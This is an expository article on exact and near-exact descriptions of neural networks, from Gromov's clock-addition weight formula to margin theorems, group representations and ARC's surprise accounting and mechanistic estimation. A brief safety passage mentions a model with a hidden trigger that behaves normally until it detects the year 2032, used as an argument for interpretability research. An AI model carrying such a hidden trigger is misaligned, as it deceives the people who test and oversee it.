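# Exact and near-exact descriptions of neural networks beyond symmetric toy tasks

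## Networks, symmetry and one exactly solved task

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Usually nobody can describe what the trained network computes much more briefly than by listing all its weights. For a few small networks, people can give an exact description, meaning a statement about the network's weights, outputs, training path or accuracy that holds with no error term under stated assumptions. The standard example is a network that adds numbers on a clock face, where 5 hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a formula for weights that solve this task. Clock addition is unusually symmetric, though, and most tasks people want networks to do, such as predicting the next word of a text, do not look symmetric.

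### How a network computes and how it learns

The simplest network of interest has two layers. Its input is a list of numbers, x. A first matrix of weights, W₁, multiplies x and produces one number for each of N hidden neurons (N is the network's width). An activation function σ changes each of those numbers on its own, and a second matrix, W₂, mixes the results into the outputs:

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x)

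Without the activation function, the two matrices would multiply into one, and the network could compute only linear functions of its input. A common choice in practice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Theorists often prefer the quadratic activation, z², because squaring a sum produces products, such as the 2ab in (a + b)², which they can trace through the rest of the network with ordinary algebra.

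When the task is to pick one of several answers, the network outputs one number, called a logit, for each possible answer. It picks the answer with the largest logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones on the training examples. Gradient descent works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss and η for the step size, each step replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ). As the steps become infinitely small, the path of the weights turns into a smooth curve that obeys a differential equation:

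dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

This limit is called gradient flow. Theorists use it because they can sometimes solve differential equations in terms of standard functions, but can almost never do so for a long sequence of finite steps.

Much of the theory depends on splitting an object into modes, which are pieces that do not interact. The singular value decomposition does this for a matrix by writing it as a rotation, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation (the rotations may include reflections). The matrix therefore sends each of a set of perpendicular input directions to its own output direction, multiplied by a factor called the singular value. For instance, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Any other input is a mixture of those two directions, and the matrix acts on each part separately.

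Language models use a larger design, the transformer. Text enters it as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix assigns each token a vector, which starts the residual stream at that token's position. The stream is a running total that every later component reads from and adds its output to. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it compares a "query" vector with the "key" vectors of that position and the earlier ones. A softmax turns the resulting scores into proportions, which the head uses as weights to sum the "value" vectors of the same positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a two-layer network of the kind described above, applied to each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a logit for every possible next token.

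### Clock arithmetic and its symmetry

Addition modulo p adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by p, like addition on a clock with hours numbered 0 to p − 1. With p = 7, 5 + 4 = 2. A network for this task takes a pair (m, n) and outputs p logits, one for each possible answer q. The task is a table with p² entries.

If the first number moves forward by s hours and the second by t, the answer moves forward by s + t, whatever the numbers are. Relabelling the inputs and the output in this way therefore leaves the addition table unchanged. The turns of a clock form a group, which is a collection of operations where doing any two in succession is the same as doing one operation in the collection, one operation does nothing, and each operation has one that undoes it. A task symmetry is a group of relabellings of inputs and outputs that leaves the task unchanged. Addition modulo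 p has p² relabellings of this kind, one for each choice of s and t, so a seven-hour clock has 49.

A cosine that completes a whole number k of cycles around the clock, cos(2πkm/p + φ), has frequency k and phase φ. Waves like this fit the structure well because turning the clock by s hours adds 2πks/p to the phase and leaves the frequency unchanged. Any list of p numbers is a sum of these waves, called the Fourier modes of the clock, and the discrete Fourier transform finds how much of each frequency the list contains. Frequencies k and p − k give the same waves at the p hours, so an odd p allows (p − 1)/2 different frequencies besides the constant. This gives three frequencies for p = 7 and 48 for p = 97.

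### A formula for the weights

Gromov's network has two layers and the quadratic activation. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in the number's place and 0 everywhere else, so multiplying by a weight matrix just picks out one column. A hidden neuron therefore has a weight u(m) for each possible first number, a weight v(n) for each second number and an outgoing weight w(q) for each answer. Its contribution to the logit of q is

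w(q) · (u(m) + v(n))²

The formula gives each neuron a frequency k and sets, up to a constant scale,

u(m) = cos(2πkm/p + φ)

v(n) = cos(2πkn/p + ψ)

w(q) = cos(2πkq/p + φ + ψ)

The phases φ and ψ are random and differ from neuron to neuron, but the output phase must equal their sum.

To see why, write A and B for the two input angles and C for the output angle. Squaring gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

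Squaring creates the product 2 cos A cos B, which contains the useful term cos(A + B), a wave in m + n. Multiplying everything by cos C then splits each of the four waves in two and turns the constant 1 into cos C, which makes nine waves in all. *To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) lists all nine. The random phases cancel only in cos(A + B − C), because A + B − C = 2πk(m + n − q)/p. The other eight waves keep some combination of the phases, such as φ − ψ or 2φ + 2ψ.

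When the outputs of all N neurons are added, the phase-free waves all peak at the right answer, so their total there grows in proportion to N. The other eight waves in each neuron have random phases and partly cancel, so their total grows only like √N. The error relative to the signal therefore shrinks like 1/√N, the rate that Doshi and colleagues give. Roughly, the eight unwanted waves in one neuron have a combined variance of about 1 and the wanted wave has height ½, so the typical error in a logit is about 2/√N of the signal, or 9% with 500 neurons. As Gromov points out, the formula is approximate at any finite width.

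What remains is to add the phase-free waves over the frequencies. Let d = m + n − q be the distance between the true sum and the candidate answer. If every frequency is equally common, the logit of q is proportional to

1 + cos(2πd/p) + cos(2π·2d/p) + … + cos(2π(p − 1)d/p)

which equals p when d is a multiple of p and 0 otherwise. For p = 7 and the sum 5 + 4, the terms are:

| Candidate q | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 | Sum |
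|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 0 |

Candidates 3, 4 and 5 repeat the rows for 1, 0 and 6, because they lie equally far from 2 on the other side of the clock. All seven waves peak at the right answer. At a wrong answer, their values are the horizontal coordinates of seven evenly spaced points on a circle, which average to zero.

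A single frequency can be enough for a network that only has to rank the right answer first, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). In the column for k = 1, candidate 2 already has the highest score, with 1 against 0.62 for its neighbours. On a 97-hour clock, those scores would be 1 and 0.998, and a little noise would erase the lead. Extra frequencies push the scores of the wrong answers further down.

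The random phases are a convenience, and *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) has a construction that does without them and leaves no error at all. For each frequency it uses eight neurons whose input weights are fixed sines and cosines with chosen signs, and it subtracts their squares in pairs. With a = 2πkm/p and b = 2πkn/p, one such pair gives

(cos a + cos b)² − (cos a − cos b)² = 4 cos a cos b

The matching pair of sines gives 4 sin a sin b, and subtracting this from 4 cos a cos b gives exactly 4 cos(a + b). The other four neurons similarly produce 4 sin(a + b). The output weights combine the two into 4 cos(2πkd/p), and the sum over frequencies is exactly 4p at the right answer and 0 elsewhere. The construction needs 8p neurons, or at most 4p when p is odd, so the seven-hour clock needs at most 28.

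### What training finds

On this task, training comes close to the weights given by the formula, though training need not find a solution just because someone can write it down. Gromov trained networks on part of the addition table and found nearly periodic weights, with output phases that clustered tightly around the sum of the two input phases. The runs showed grokking, a sudden jump in accuracy on unseen pairs long after the network has fitted its training pairs. Doshi and colleagues found the same kind of periodic weights with 500 hidden neurons and p = 97. The match is not perfect, because even the final weights in Gromov's runs contained some noise at other frequencies. His trained networks also reached full accuracy at a smaller width than the formula did, since an optimiser can tune individual phases to cancel better than random ones.

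The pattern also appears with ReLU activations. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained networks with 512 ReLU neurons for p = 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. The researchers then replaced the ReLU in the trained networks without changing any weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with z² or |z| but fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 answers, with z or z³. This fits the derivation above, in which squaring produces the wave in m + n. Both z² and |z| are even functions, and the ReLU has an even part because it equals (z + |z|)/2, but z and z³ have no even part.

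These networks use the same weights for both inputs, so φ = ψ. The unwanted waves with phase φ − ψ then have zero phase too, and they no longer cancel. For an idealised quadratic version, He and colleagues prove that this leaves false peaks at 2m and 2n, each half as high as the true one. For 5 + 4 on the seven-hour clock, the false peaks would be at 3 and 1. The correct answer still has the largest logit, but the other logits are no longer all zero.

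Gromov had only numerical evidence that the cosine weights work with ReLU. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves that they do in the limit of large width. Averaged over the random phases, a ReLU neuron contributes 4/(3π²) · cos(2πkd/p), the same phase-free wave with a height of about 0.135. But the paper's bound on the chance of a wrong answer is very loose. Even for p = 7, it gives no guarantee below roughly 73,000 neurons, while the trained ReLU networks above solve p = 23 with 512.

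Depen Morwani and colleagues proved a theorem in the other direction, which *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates. It concerns the margin, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds that of the best wrong answer for weights of a given overall size. If a quadratic network has at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons and the largest possible margin on the full table, then each neuron has cosine weights at a single frequency, the phases obey Gromov's condition, and every frequency occurs in at least one neuron.

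### Beyond addition

Gromov showed that the formula extends somewhat beyond its original task, to any rule of the form f₁(m) + f₂(n) modulo p. For m² + n², for example, the input weights become cos(2πkm²/p + φ) and cos(2πkn²/p + ψ), and the rest of the argument is unchanged. The formula still works here even though the inputs lack the simple symmetry of plain addition, in which adding 1 to m always changes the answer by the same amount.

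The 2023 paper had no formula for multiplication, although networks could learn it. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives one based on logarithms. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except zero is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents modulo 6. For example, 2 × 4 = 3² × 3⁴ = 3⁶ = 1. Zero needs separate weights. The paper also combines multiplication and addition networks to handle arbitrary polynomials, including some that ordinary training fails on. One is m³ + mn² + n, where Gromov's trained networks never exceeded 1% accuracy on unseen pairs.

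All of these formulas contain clock addition, even where the task as a whole looks irregular. Perhaps such a formula requires a group, or perhaps researchers looked first where the algebra was familiar. It is therefore unclear whether such a formula exists only because the task is symmetric.

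## What can be described exactly, and what counts as near-exact

Whether an exact description needs symmetry depends partly on what it describes. Gromov's formula gives weights that someone could set by hand. Other exact results describe the weights that training finds, the path those weights take during training, or the function that the trained network computes, and some give only a single aggregate number, such as the accuracy over all inputs. An exact description of one of these five objects often doesn't provide one for the others.

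### Five objects of description

Hand-built weights prove that a network can do a task, but training may find a different solution or fail altogether, as ordinary training does for m³ + mn² + n on the clock. Even a hand-built network based on a trained one may differ from it, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) found while studying *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny trained networks. One of these has 432 weights and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. From the roles of five of its 16 hidden neurons, the researchers worked out how to build a network by hand that reaches 99%. But the hand-built network has 22 hidden neurons, and the researchers could not match most of the trained network's neurons to any of them.

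Knowing the function does not reveal the weights either. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves every output the same, so infinitely many sets of weights compute the same function. Which set training reaches depends on where it starts. Take a network with two weights, a and b, that outputs abx, and train it to output x by gradient flow on the loss ½(ab − 1)². The weights obey

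da/dt = −(ab − 1)b

db/dt = −(ab − 1)a

It follows that a · da/dt = b · db/dt, so a² − b² never changes. If training starts at a = 1 and b = 0, it must end where ab = 1 and a² − b² = 1, at about a = 1.27 and b = 0.79. If it starts at a = 2 and b = 0, it ends at about a = 2.06 and b = 0.49. Both trained networks output exactly x. This argument gives only the end of the path, and finding the timing requires solving the equations in full.

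A network's average output can sometimes be computed exactly without knowing its weights. For example, a two-layer network with the activation z³ satisfies f(−x) = −f(x), so its average output is exactly 0 whenever x and −x are equally likely. Accuracy, on the other hand, can be hard to compute even when the weights are known. The weights determine it in principle, but if the network reads 100 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰ inputs to check.

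### Why exactness needs compression

The full list of a network's weights describes it exactly, even if nobody understands the network. An exact description is therefore useful only if it is also much shorter than that list or much easier to reason with. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about maps in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. A map that showed the world at full resolution would be as large as the world and of little use.

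Gromov's formula passes this test easily. A network of his design with p = 97 and 500 hidden neurons has 145,500 weights, but the formula needs only a frequency and two phases for each neuron, or 1,500 numbers. The function the network computes has an even shorter description. The rule "add and keep the remainder" fits on one line and works for any modulus, while a lookup table for addition modulo 97 needs 9,409 entries and works only for that modulus.

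Some networks may have no such rule. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, a lookup table could be the best explanation of its behaviour. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC accepts the table if no other explanation has lower total surprise. ARC also points out that a random string of digits has no description shorter than itself, yet calling it random covers everything important about it. A good description of a network might likewise give a formula for the structured part of the weights and treat the rest as noise.

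Without such a standard, it is hard to choose between rival explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research groups that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid explanations with contradictory mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities, and that researchers have neglected simplicity as a criterion.

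### Proof length against tightness

One way to grade a nearly exact description is by what it helps to prove. A compact proof establishes a lower bound on a network's accuracy and is much shorter than checking every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), the researcher writes a procedure that takes a network's weights and returns a number b. An ordinary mathematical argument shows that, for any network of that design, b never exceeds the true accuracy. Running the procedure on a particular network completes the proof for that network.

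The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run, and its tightness is the lower bound b divided by the true accuracy. Running the network on every input gives a perfect tightness of 1, but the proof is extremely long. Stating that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work but tells us nothing. Understanding the network should allow proofs that are both short and fairly tight, and Gross and colleagues tested this on small transformers that pick the largest number in a list.

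A proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose that 100 parts of a network each add an error of at most 0.01. If the errors have independent random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof that cannot rule out all the errors having the same sign must allow for a total of 1, which may make the bound useless.

### Squared error against compute

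Another way to grade a description is to use it to estimate the network's average behaviour and measure the error. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and average the outputs. With s inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by s. For the 95.3% accurate network above, 10,000 random inputs give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points.

A mechanistic estimate is instead deduced from the weights. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the rule with a network that takes n binary digits, where a rough analysis of the weights suggests an average output of 0. Someone then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling estimate would now be 1, but the mechanistic estimate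 would be only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the analysis connects those 100 inputs to the others. If the network always outputs 1, there should be a reason in the weights, and the estimate should change once someone supplies it.

ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computing, if it has a suitable explanation roughly no longer than the network's weights. The first version had a loophole, since the "explanation" could contain the answer. ARC closed it by requiring good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the same network, too many for a short explanation to list all the answers.

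*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling on wide networks with random weights. For trained networks, the paper conjectures that a method with access to the training history can match any other way of estimating. If so, one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without playing a game, by reasoning about the rules and the two networks' strategies. ARC has done nothing close to this with trained networks, and would consider it a major breakthrough if a mechanistic estimate just matched sampling on the 432-weight network.

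### Surprise accounting

Surprise accounting measures in bits how much an explanation had to check and how much it leaves unexplained. An event with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries one bit. The total for an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight binary inputs. The inputs feed two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates, and a final OR gate combines the halves. The circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so the 256 outputs carry 256 bits of surprise.

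Noticing that the last gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three times out of four, so the remaining surprise drops to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. It takes 15 more checks to confirm that the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern, and another seven to confirm that every AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other. Together, these facts mean one half always computes the opposite of the other, so one of the two must be TRUE.

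| Explanation | Estimated share of TRUE | Squared error | Explanation (bits) | Remaining (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 75% | 0.063 | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT gates | 78% | 0.048 | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the AND and OR gates | 100% | 0 | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC considers an object fully understood when the total surprise, here 23 bits, is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the object. For example, picking the best of a million random candidates takes about 20 bits of optimisation, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The circuit's designer copied and negated a random half-circuit. This fixed exactly the 23 choices that the explanation checks, so there is probably nothing more to find.

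Nobody knows precisely the amount of optimisation in a trained network. The storage size of the weights gives an upper limit, but the true figure could be far lower. For a network with ten weights, ARC reached a total of about 40 bits and judged that this plausibly matched the amount of optimisation.

### Where the measures disagree

The three measures already give different results on this circuit. Adding the pattern of NOT gates cuts the squared error by almost a quarter but improves the total surprise by less than a tenth of a bit, because the extra checks add nearly as many bits as they explain. Neither of the first two explanations proves that the output is always TRUE, since an OR gate gives FALSE when both inputs are FALSE. Checking all 256 inputs proves it and leaves no squared error, but it explains nothing, and the total surprise stays at 256 bits.

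An estimate can also be accurate where a proof is weak. For example, one can treat the digits of π as random and estimate, without a proof, that a tenth of them are zeros. ARC applied similar reasoning to the transformers of Gross and colleagues by approximating the error terms instead of bounding them, and got much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. Such an estimate guarantees nothing, and it has to be revised if someone points out structure that it missed.

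Squared error is least informative for rare events. If a network fails on one input in 10¹⁸, guessing that it never fails requires no computation and has a squared error of 10⁻³⁶. Estimating the failure rate from a million random inputs gives an expected squared error of about 10⁻²⁴, and sampling remains worse than the guess by this measure until the number of samples passes 10¹⁸. *ARC's Outperforming Random Sampling Explained* makes the same point with a combination lock that almost never opens, where the trivial answer of zero is already so accurate in absolute terms that a real method can hardly improve on it.

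Structure can help where squared error is uninformative. In an example from ARC, a failure happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the three estimates, which gives a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ from about three million samples.

### Laws for many networks and claims about one

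Simon and colleagues think that tracking individual parameters in practical systems is nearly hopeless, and that a theory of deep learning should instead predict coarse aggregates, much as the gas laws predict pressure without tracking each molecule. They call this programme "learning mechanics".

One of their examples is the sharpness of the loss, meaning its curvature in the steepest direction. When the loss is ½λw², a gradient step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, so w grows without limit once the curvature λ exceeds 2/η. In real networks trained on all their data at once, the sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η (20 for a step size of 0.1) and then hovers there. The law is simple and accurate, and it holds for very different networks, but it doesn't describe what any of them has learned.

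Exactly solvable models provide intuition for this programme, but the best understood ones are linear in some respect. Deep linear networks have no activation functions, so their output is linear in the input, though not in the weights. Linearised networks keep the activation functions but approximate the output as a linear function of the weights around their starting values, so they cannot learn new internal features. Gromov's clock network is nonlinear in both the input and the weights. Simon and colleagues list modular arithmetic among several partly solved cases of this kind, but find no unified framework for them. They also expect learning mechanics to break down for many small or handcrafted networks, so a theory that works for large models may not cover the networks that have formulas today.

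Simon and colleagues defend the search for a theory of deep learning against the objection that decades of work have not produced one. They argue that deep learning's success is recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that experiments are cheap. They concede that a theory of whole language models is far off, but point to partial theories that are already useful, such as rules for carrying over training settings from small models to large ones. They say that a theory of deep learning and a theory of data are both necessary, in reply to those who want only the latter. They also argue that if AI systems come to understand themselves before people do, people will still need a theory they can follow to oversee those systems.

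*Quick Paper Review*, a response on the forum LessWrong, finds the case for some theory stronger than the case for its usefulness. It sees little practical benefit so far beyond rules for scaling training settings, and notes that simple toy models or experiments can also produce those rules. Its main complaint is that learning mechanics does not try to work out the algorithm inside any particular network and could not serve as a tool for auditing one. *The Paper That Killed Deep Learning Theory* contains the harsher criticism that researchers have lowered their ambitions until the field is no longer interesting.

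The complaint about scope matters most for safety. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. They consider an account of the mechanism most necessary for ruling out capabilities, finding hidden intentions, and giving guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs. Hilton (2025) gives the example in *Low probability estimation* of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such failures can be too rare to find by sampling but become common when conditions change.

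Some averages are still useful. ARC ultimately wants to estimate the probability that a given model causes a catastrophe, which is an average over inputs. But this estimate has to come from that model's own weights, because a law that predicts the loss from a model's size and training data would give almost the same number for a model with a hidden trigger as for one without.

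## What symmetry contributes to a closed-form solution

One explanation for the clock addition in every weight formula so far is that closed forms, meaning formulas in standard functions that give the answer without running or training the network, depend on symmetry. The argument has four premises:

1. A task's symmetry group fixes in advance the modes into which the task splits.
2. The training equations, or the conditions for the best possible weights, then separate into one problem per mode.
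3. Each of these problems is small enough to solve.
4. Most real tasks have no such group.

To conclude that exact solutions will stay rare, one also has to assume that only a group can supply suitable modes.

### Why shifts share their modes

The matrix S takes a list of p numbers, arranged like the hours on a clock, and moves every entry one hour around. For some lists, this shift has the same effect as multiplying by a constant ω, so x(m + 1) = ω · x(m). After p shifts the list is back where it started, so ωᵖ = 1. The solutions are ω = e^(2πik/p) for integers k, and the corresponding lists are the Fourier modes x(m) = e^(2πikm/p), whose real and imaginary parts are the cosine and sine of frequency k.

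A shift by s hours applies S s times, so it has the same modes and multiplies mode k by ωˢ. Any weighted sum of shifts also has these modes, and this includes every shift-invariant matrix, meaning one whose entries depend only on how far apart the row and column are on the clock. For example, replacing each number by the average of its two neighbours multiplies frequency k by cos(2πk/p), which is 0.62 for the lowest frequency on a seven-hour clock. The Fourier transform therefore gives one set of modes in which every shift-invariant matrix acts separately on each mode, which is called simultaneous diagonalisation.

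For each first number m, the data give a table with a row for each second number n, a column for each answer q and a 1 wherever q is correct. This table is the matrix of a shift by m hours. Wang and colleagues derive the Fourier modes from these tables, whereas earlier analyses of training assumed the modes. So anyone who knows the addition table can write down the modes before training a network.

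### Irreducible representations

Shifts commute, meaning their order doesn't matter, but the operations in many groups do not. With three cards, swapping the first two and then the last two gives a different result from swapping in the opposite order. Diagonal matrices always commute, so no choice of modes can make all the card-shuffle matrices diagonal.

Representation theory offers the nearest substitute. A representation assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to each element g of a group, so that ρ(g)ρ(h) = ρ(gh). On the clock, frequency k represents a turn of s hours by the rotation matrix

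ρ(s) = [cos θ, −sin θ; sin θ, cos θ], with θ = 2πks/p

A representation is irreducible if no smaller nonzero subspace is mapped to itself by all of its matrices. Every finite group has finitely many irreducible representations, up to a change of coordinates. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes the group Fourier transform, which splits a list indexed by the group's elements into one block for each irreducible representation.

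A representation of dimension d has a block of d² numbers. The six shuffles of three cards have irreducible representations of dimensions 1, 1 and 2, whose squares add up to 6. The 120 shuffles of five cards, which form the group S₅, have irreducible representations of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, whose squares add up to 120. With complex numbers, all irreducible representations of the clock are one-dimensional, so the shifts become fully diagonal. A group therefore always fixes the modes in advance, but one "mode" of S₅ can be as large as a 6 × 6 matrix.

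### The best weights use one frequency per neuron

Even when the modes are known, a network does not have to use them one at a time. *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* (Morwani, Edelman et al., 2024) constructs quadratic networks that perform modular addition correctly even though their neurons mix many frequencies. These networks have a smaller margin than the cosine solution, so the use of one frequency per neuron comes from the preference for a large margin.

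The reason is a short calculation. Take a neuron that contributes w(q) · (u(m) + v(n))² to the score of answer q, and average its contribution to the margin over the whole addition table. The terms with u² and v² raise all the answers equally on average, so they cancel. Only the product u(m)v(n)w(m + n) remains. Suppose the frequency-k waves in u, v and w have heights a, b and c and phases φ, ψ and χ. Waves of different frequencies average to zero when multiplied together, so the average margin is proportional to

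Σₖ aₖbₖcₖ cos(φₖ + ψₖ − χₖ)

The sum has one term per frequency, and each term is largest when χ = φ + ψ, which is Gromov's phase condition. The squares of all the neuron's heights add up to a fixed amount. If only one frequency has nonzero heights, with a = b = c = 1, the sum is 1. If the fixed amount is divided equally between two frequencies, each height falls to 0.71 and the sum is 2 × 0.71³, or 0.71. With ten frequencies, the sum is 0.32.

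This calculation concerns an average, whereas the margin of a network is its worst case over the table. Morwani and colleagues bridge the gap by combining 4(p − 1) of the best neurons so that all the table entries have exactly the same margin. The worst case then equals the average, and no network can have a worst case above the largest possible average. This gives the maximum margin in closed form:

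√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1))

For p = 71 it is about 0.00046, and a trained network with 500 neurons came close to it.

The proof needs an unusual measure of the overall size of the weights, which adds up the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, whereas ordinary regularisation adds up the squares. In quadratic networks trained with the cubic penalty, almost all the power in each neuron's input weights was at one frequency. In ReLU networks trained with the ordinary penalty, the share was typically about 90%. The link to training is also indirect, because an earlier theorem guarantees that the weights with the lowest loss approach the maximum margin as the penalty goes to zero, but not that gradient descent reaches those weights.

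The same method works for parity, where the network receives n bits and must compute whether the number of 1s among k relevant bits is even or odd. This task also has a symmetry group, since flipping a relevant bit always flips the answer. With the activation zᵏ and at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ neurons, maximum-margin neurons give the irrelevant bits zero weight and the relevant bits weights of equal size.

For groups whose irreducible representations all consist of real matrices, Morwani and colleagues prove that each neuron uses a single representation and that every representation except the trivial one appears. The theorem requires a condition on the matrices' traces (the sums of their diagonal entries), which holds for shuffles of up to five objects. For five objects (the group S₅), the theorem also requires at least 1,190 neurons, and the experiment used 2,000. If the trace condition fails, each neuron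 still uses one representation, but some representations may be missing. Non-commuting groups can therefore have closed-form optima, even though their modes are blocks.

### Training separates only approximately

The sum over frequencies also governs early training. While the weights are small, the softmax gives each answer a probability of about 1/p. He et al. show that the loss is then approximately a constant minus the total of the average margins, so gradient flow increases this total. At this stage, neurons do not affect each other, and neither do different frequencies within a neuron.

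Their network uses the same weights for both inputs. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the height of the input wave, β the height of the output wave and D the gap between twice the input phase and the output phase. The equations are

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

(The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for the two phases give a plus.) If D is less than 90°, both waves grow while the gap closes, and larger waves close it faster.

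These equations are simple enough to solve. It follows from them that α² − 2β² and α²β sin D never change. If both heights start at κ and R = β/κ is the growth of the output wave so far, then

sin D(t) = sin D(0) / (R(2R² − 1))

The output wave only has to grow by a factor of about 1.8 to bring the phases from 30° apart to 3° apart, so the weights are still small when the phases line up. If the phases match from the start, the equations reduce to dβ/dt = p(2β² − κ²), and β diverges at time 0.62/(pκ). A frequency with twice the initial height diverges in half the time. This is why a small initial advantage in height or phase usually decides which frequency dominates a neuron.

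Real weights don't become infinite. Once they are large enough to change the probabilities, the approximation fails and the neurons start to interact. The proofs of He and colleagues cover the quadratic activation, the full addition table and the stage before this happens, and the main theorems assume that each neuron starts with a single frequency. Wang and colleagues tested similar equations on the seven-hour clock by running them alongside a real network with the same 50 starting neurons. About half of the neurons settled on a frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of those. Guessing among the three possible frequencies would be right about a third of the time.

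Tian's *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* avoids assuming small weights by writing out the full squared-error loss for quadratic networks. The method applies to any commuting group. The loss has one part for each output frequency, but each part contains products of input weights at different frequencies, summed over all neurons, so training separates completely by frequency only as the width goes to infinity. The solutions are much simpler to describe than the training that reaches them. About 95% of those found by gradient descent matched Tian's constructions, which use four or six neurons per frequency. With six, a seven-hour clock needs only 18 neurons, compared with up to 28 in the exact construction described earlier.

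The activation function also matters, even when the symmetry and the modes stay the same. Wang and colleagues found that tanh networks generalised poorly on the same addition table. Like z³, tanh has no even part, so the network has no easy way to combine the two inputs.

### Longer sequences and larger modes

Marchetti and colleagues extend the analysis to networks that must multiply together a sequence of k group elements. Starting from extremely small weights, a two-layer network learns one irreducible representation at a time. The order depends on each representation's dimension and how strongly it appears in the vectors that encode the inputs. If all representations appear equally strongly, the score that decides the order is proportional to 1/d^((k−1)/2) for a real representation of dimension d. In S₅, a four-dimensional representation then scores 1.2 times as high as the six-dimensional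 one with two inputs, and about six times as high with ten.

Within each block, the researchers find the lowest possible loss and the function that achieves it, so even a matrix-sized mode can be solvable. But they assume that a set of neurons becomes active together and stays aligned with one representation while learning. They see this alignment in experiments but do not prove it.

A solvable mode can still require many neurons. A two-layer network has to cancel all the unwanted products of its inputs, and the construction uses (k + 1)2ᵏ⁻¹p neurons to add k numbers on a p-hour clock. On a seven-hour clock, that is 42 neurons for two numbers and 39,424 for ten. A recurrent network reads the inputs one at a time and can multiply each new element into a running product, so its width does not depend on k. In this construction, the matrix that carries information from step to step splits into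 one block per irreducible representation. The theory of training does not cover these recurrent networks, although gradient descent reliably found solutions in the experiments.

### A known symmetry with a disputed mechanism

Researchers disagreed about how networks perform group multiplication even though they knew its symmetry completely. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that a network turns the inputs x and y into matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them and scores each answer z by the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹). The trace is largest when z = xy, because ρ(xyz⁻¹) is then the identity matrix. For addition modulo p, the trace is 2cos(2πk(m + n − q)/p), the same wave as in Gromov's formula.

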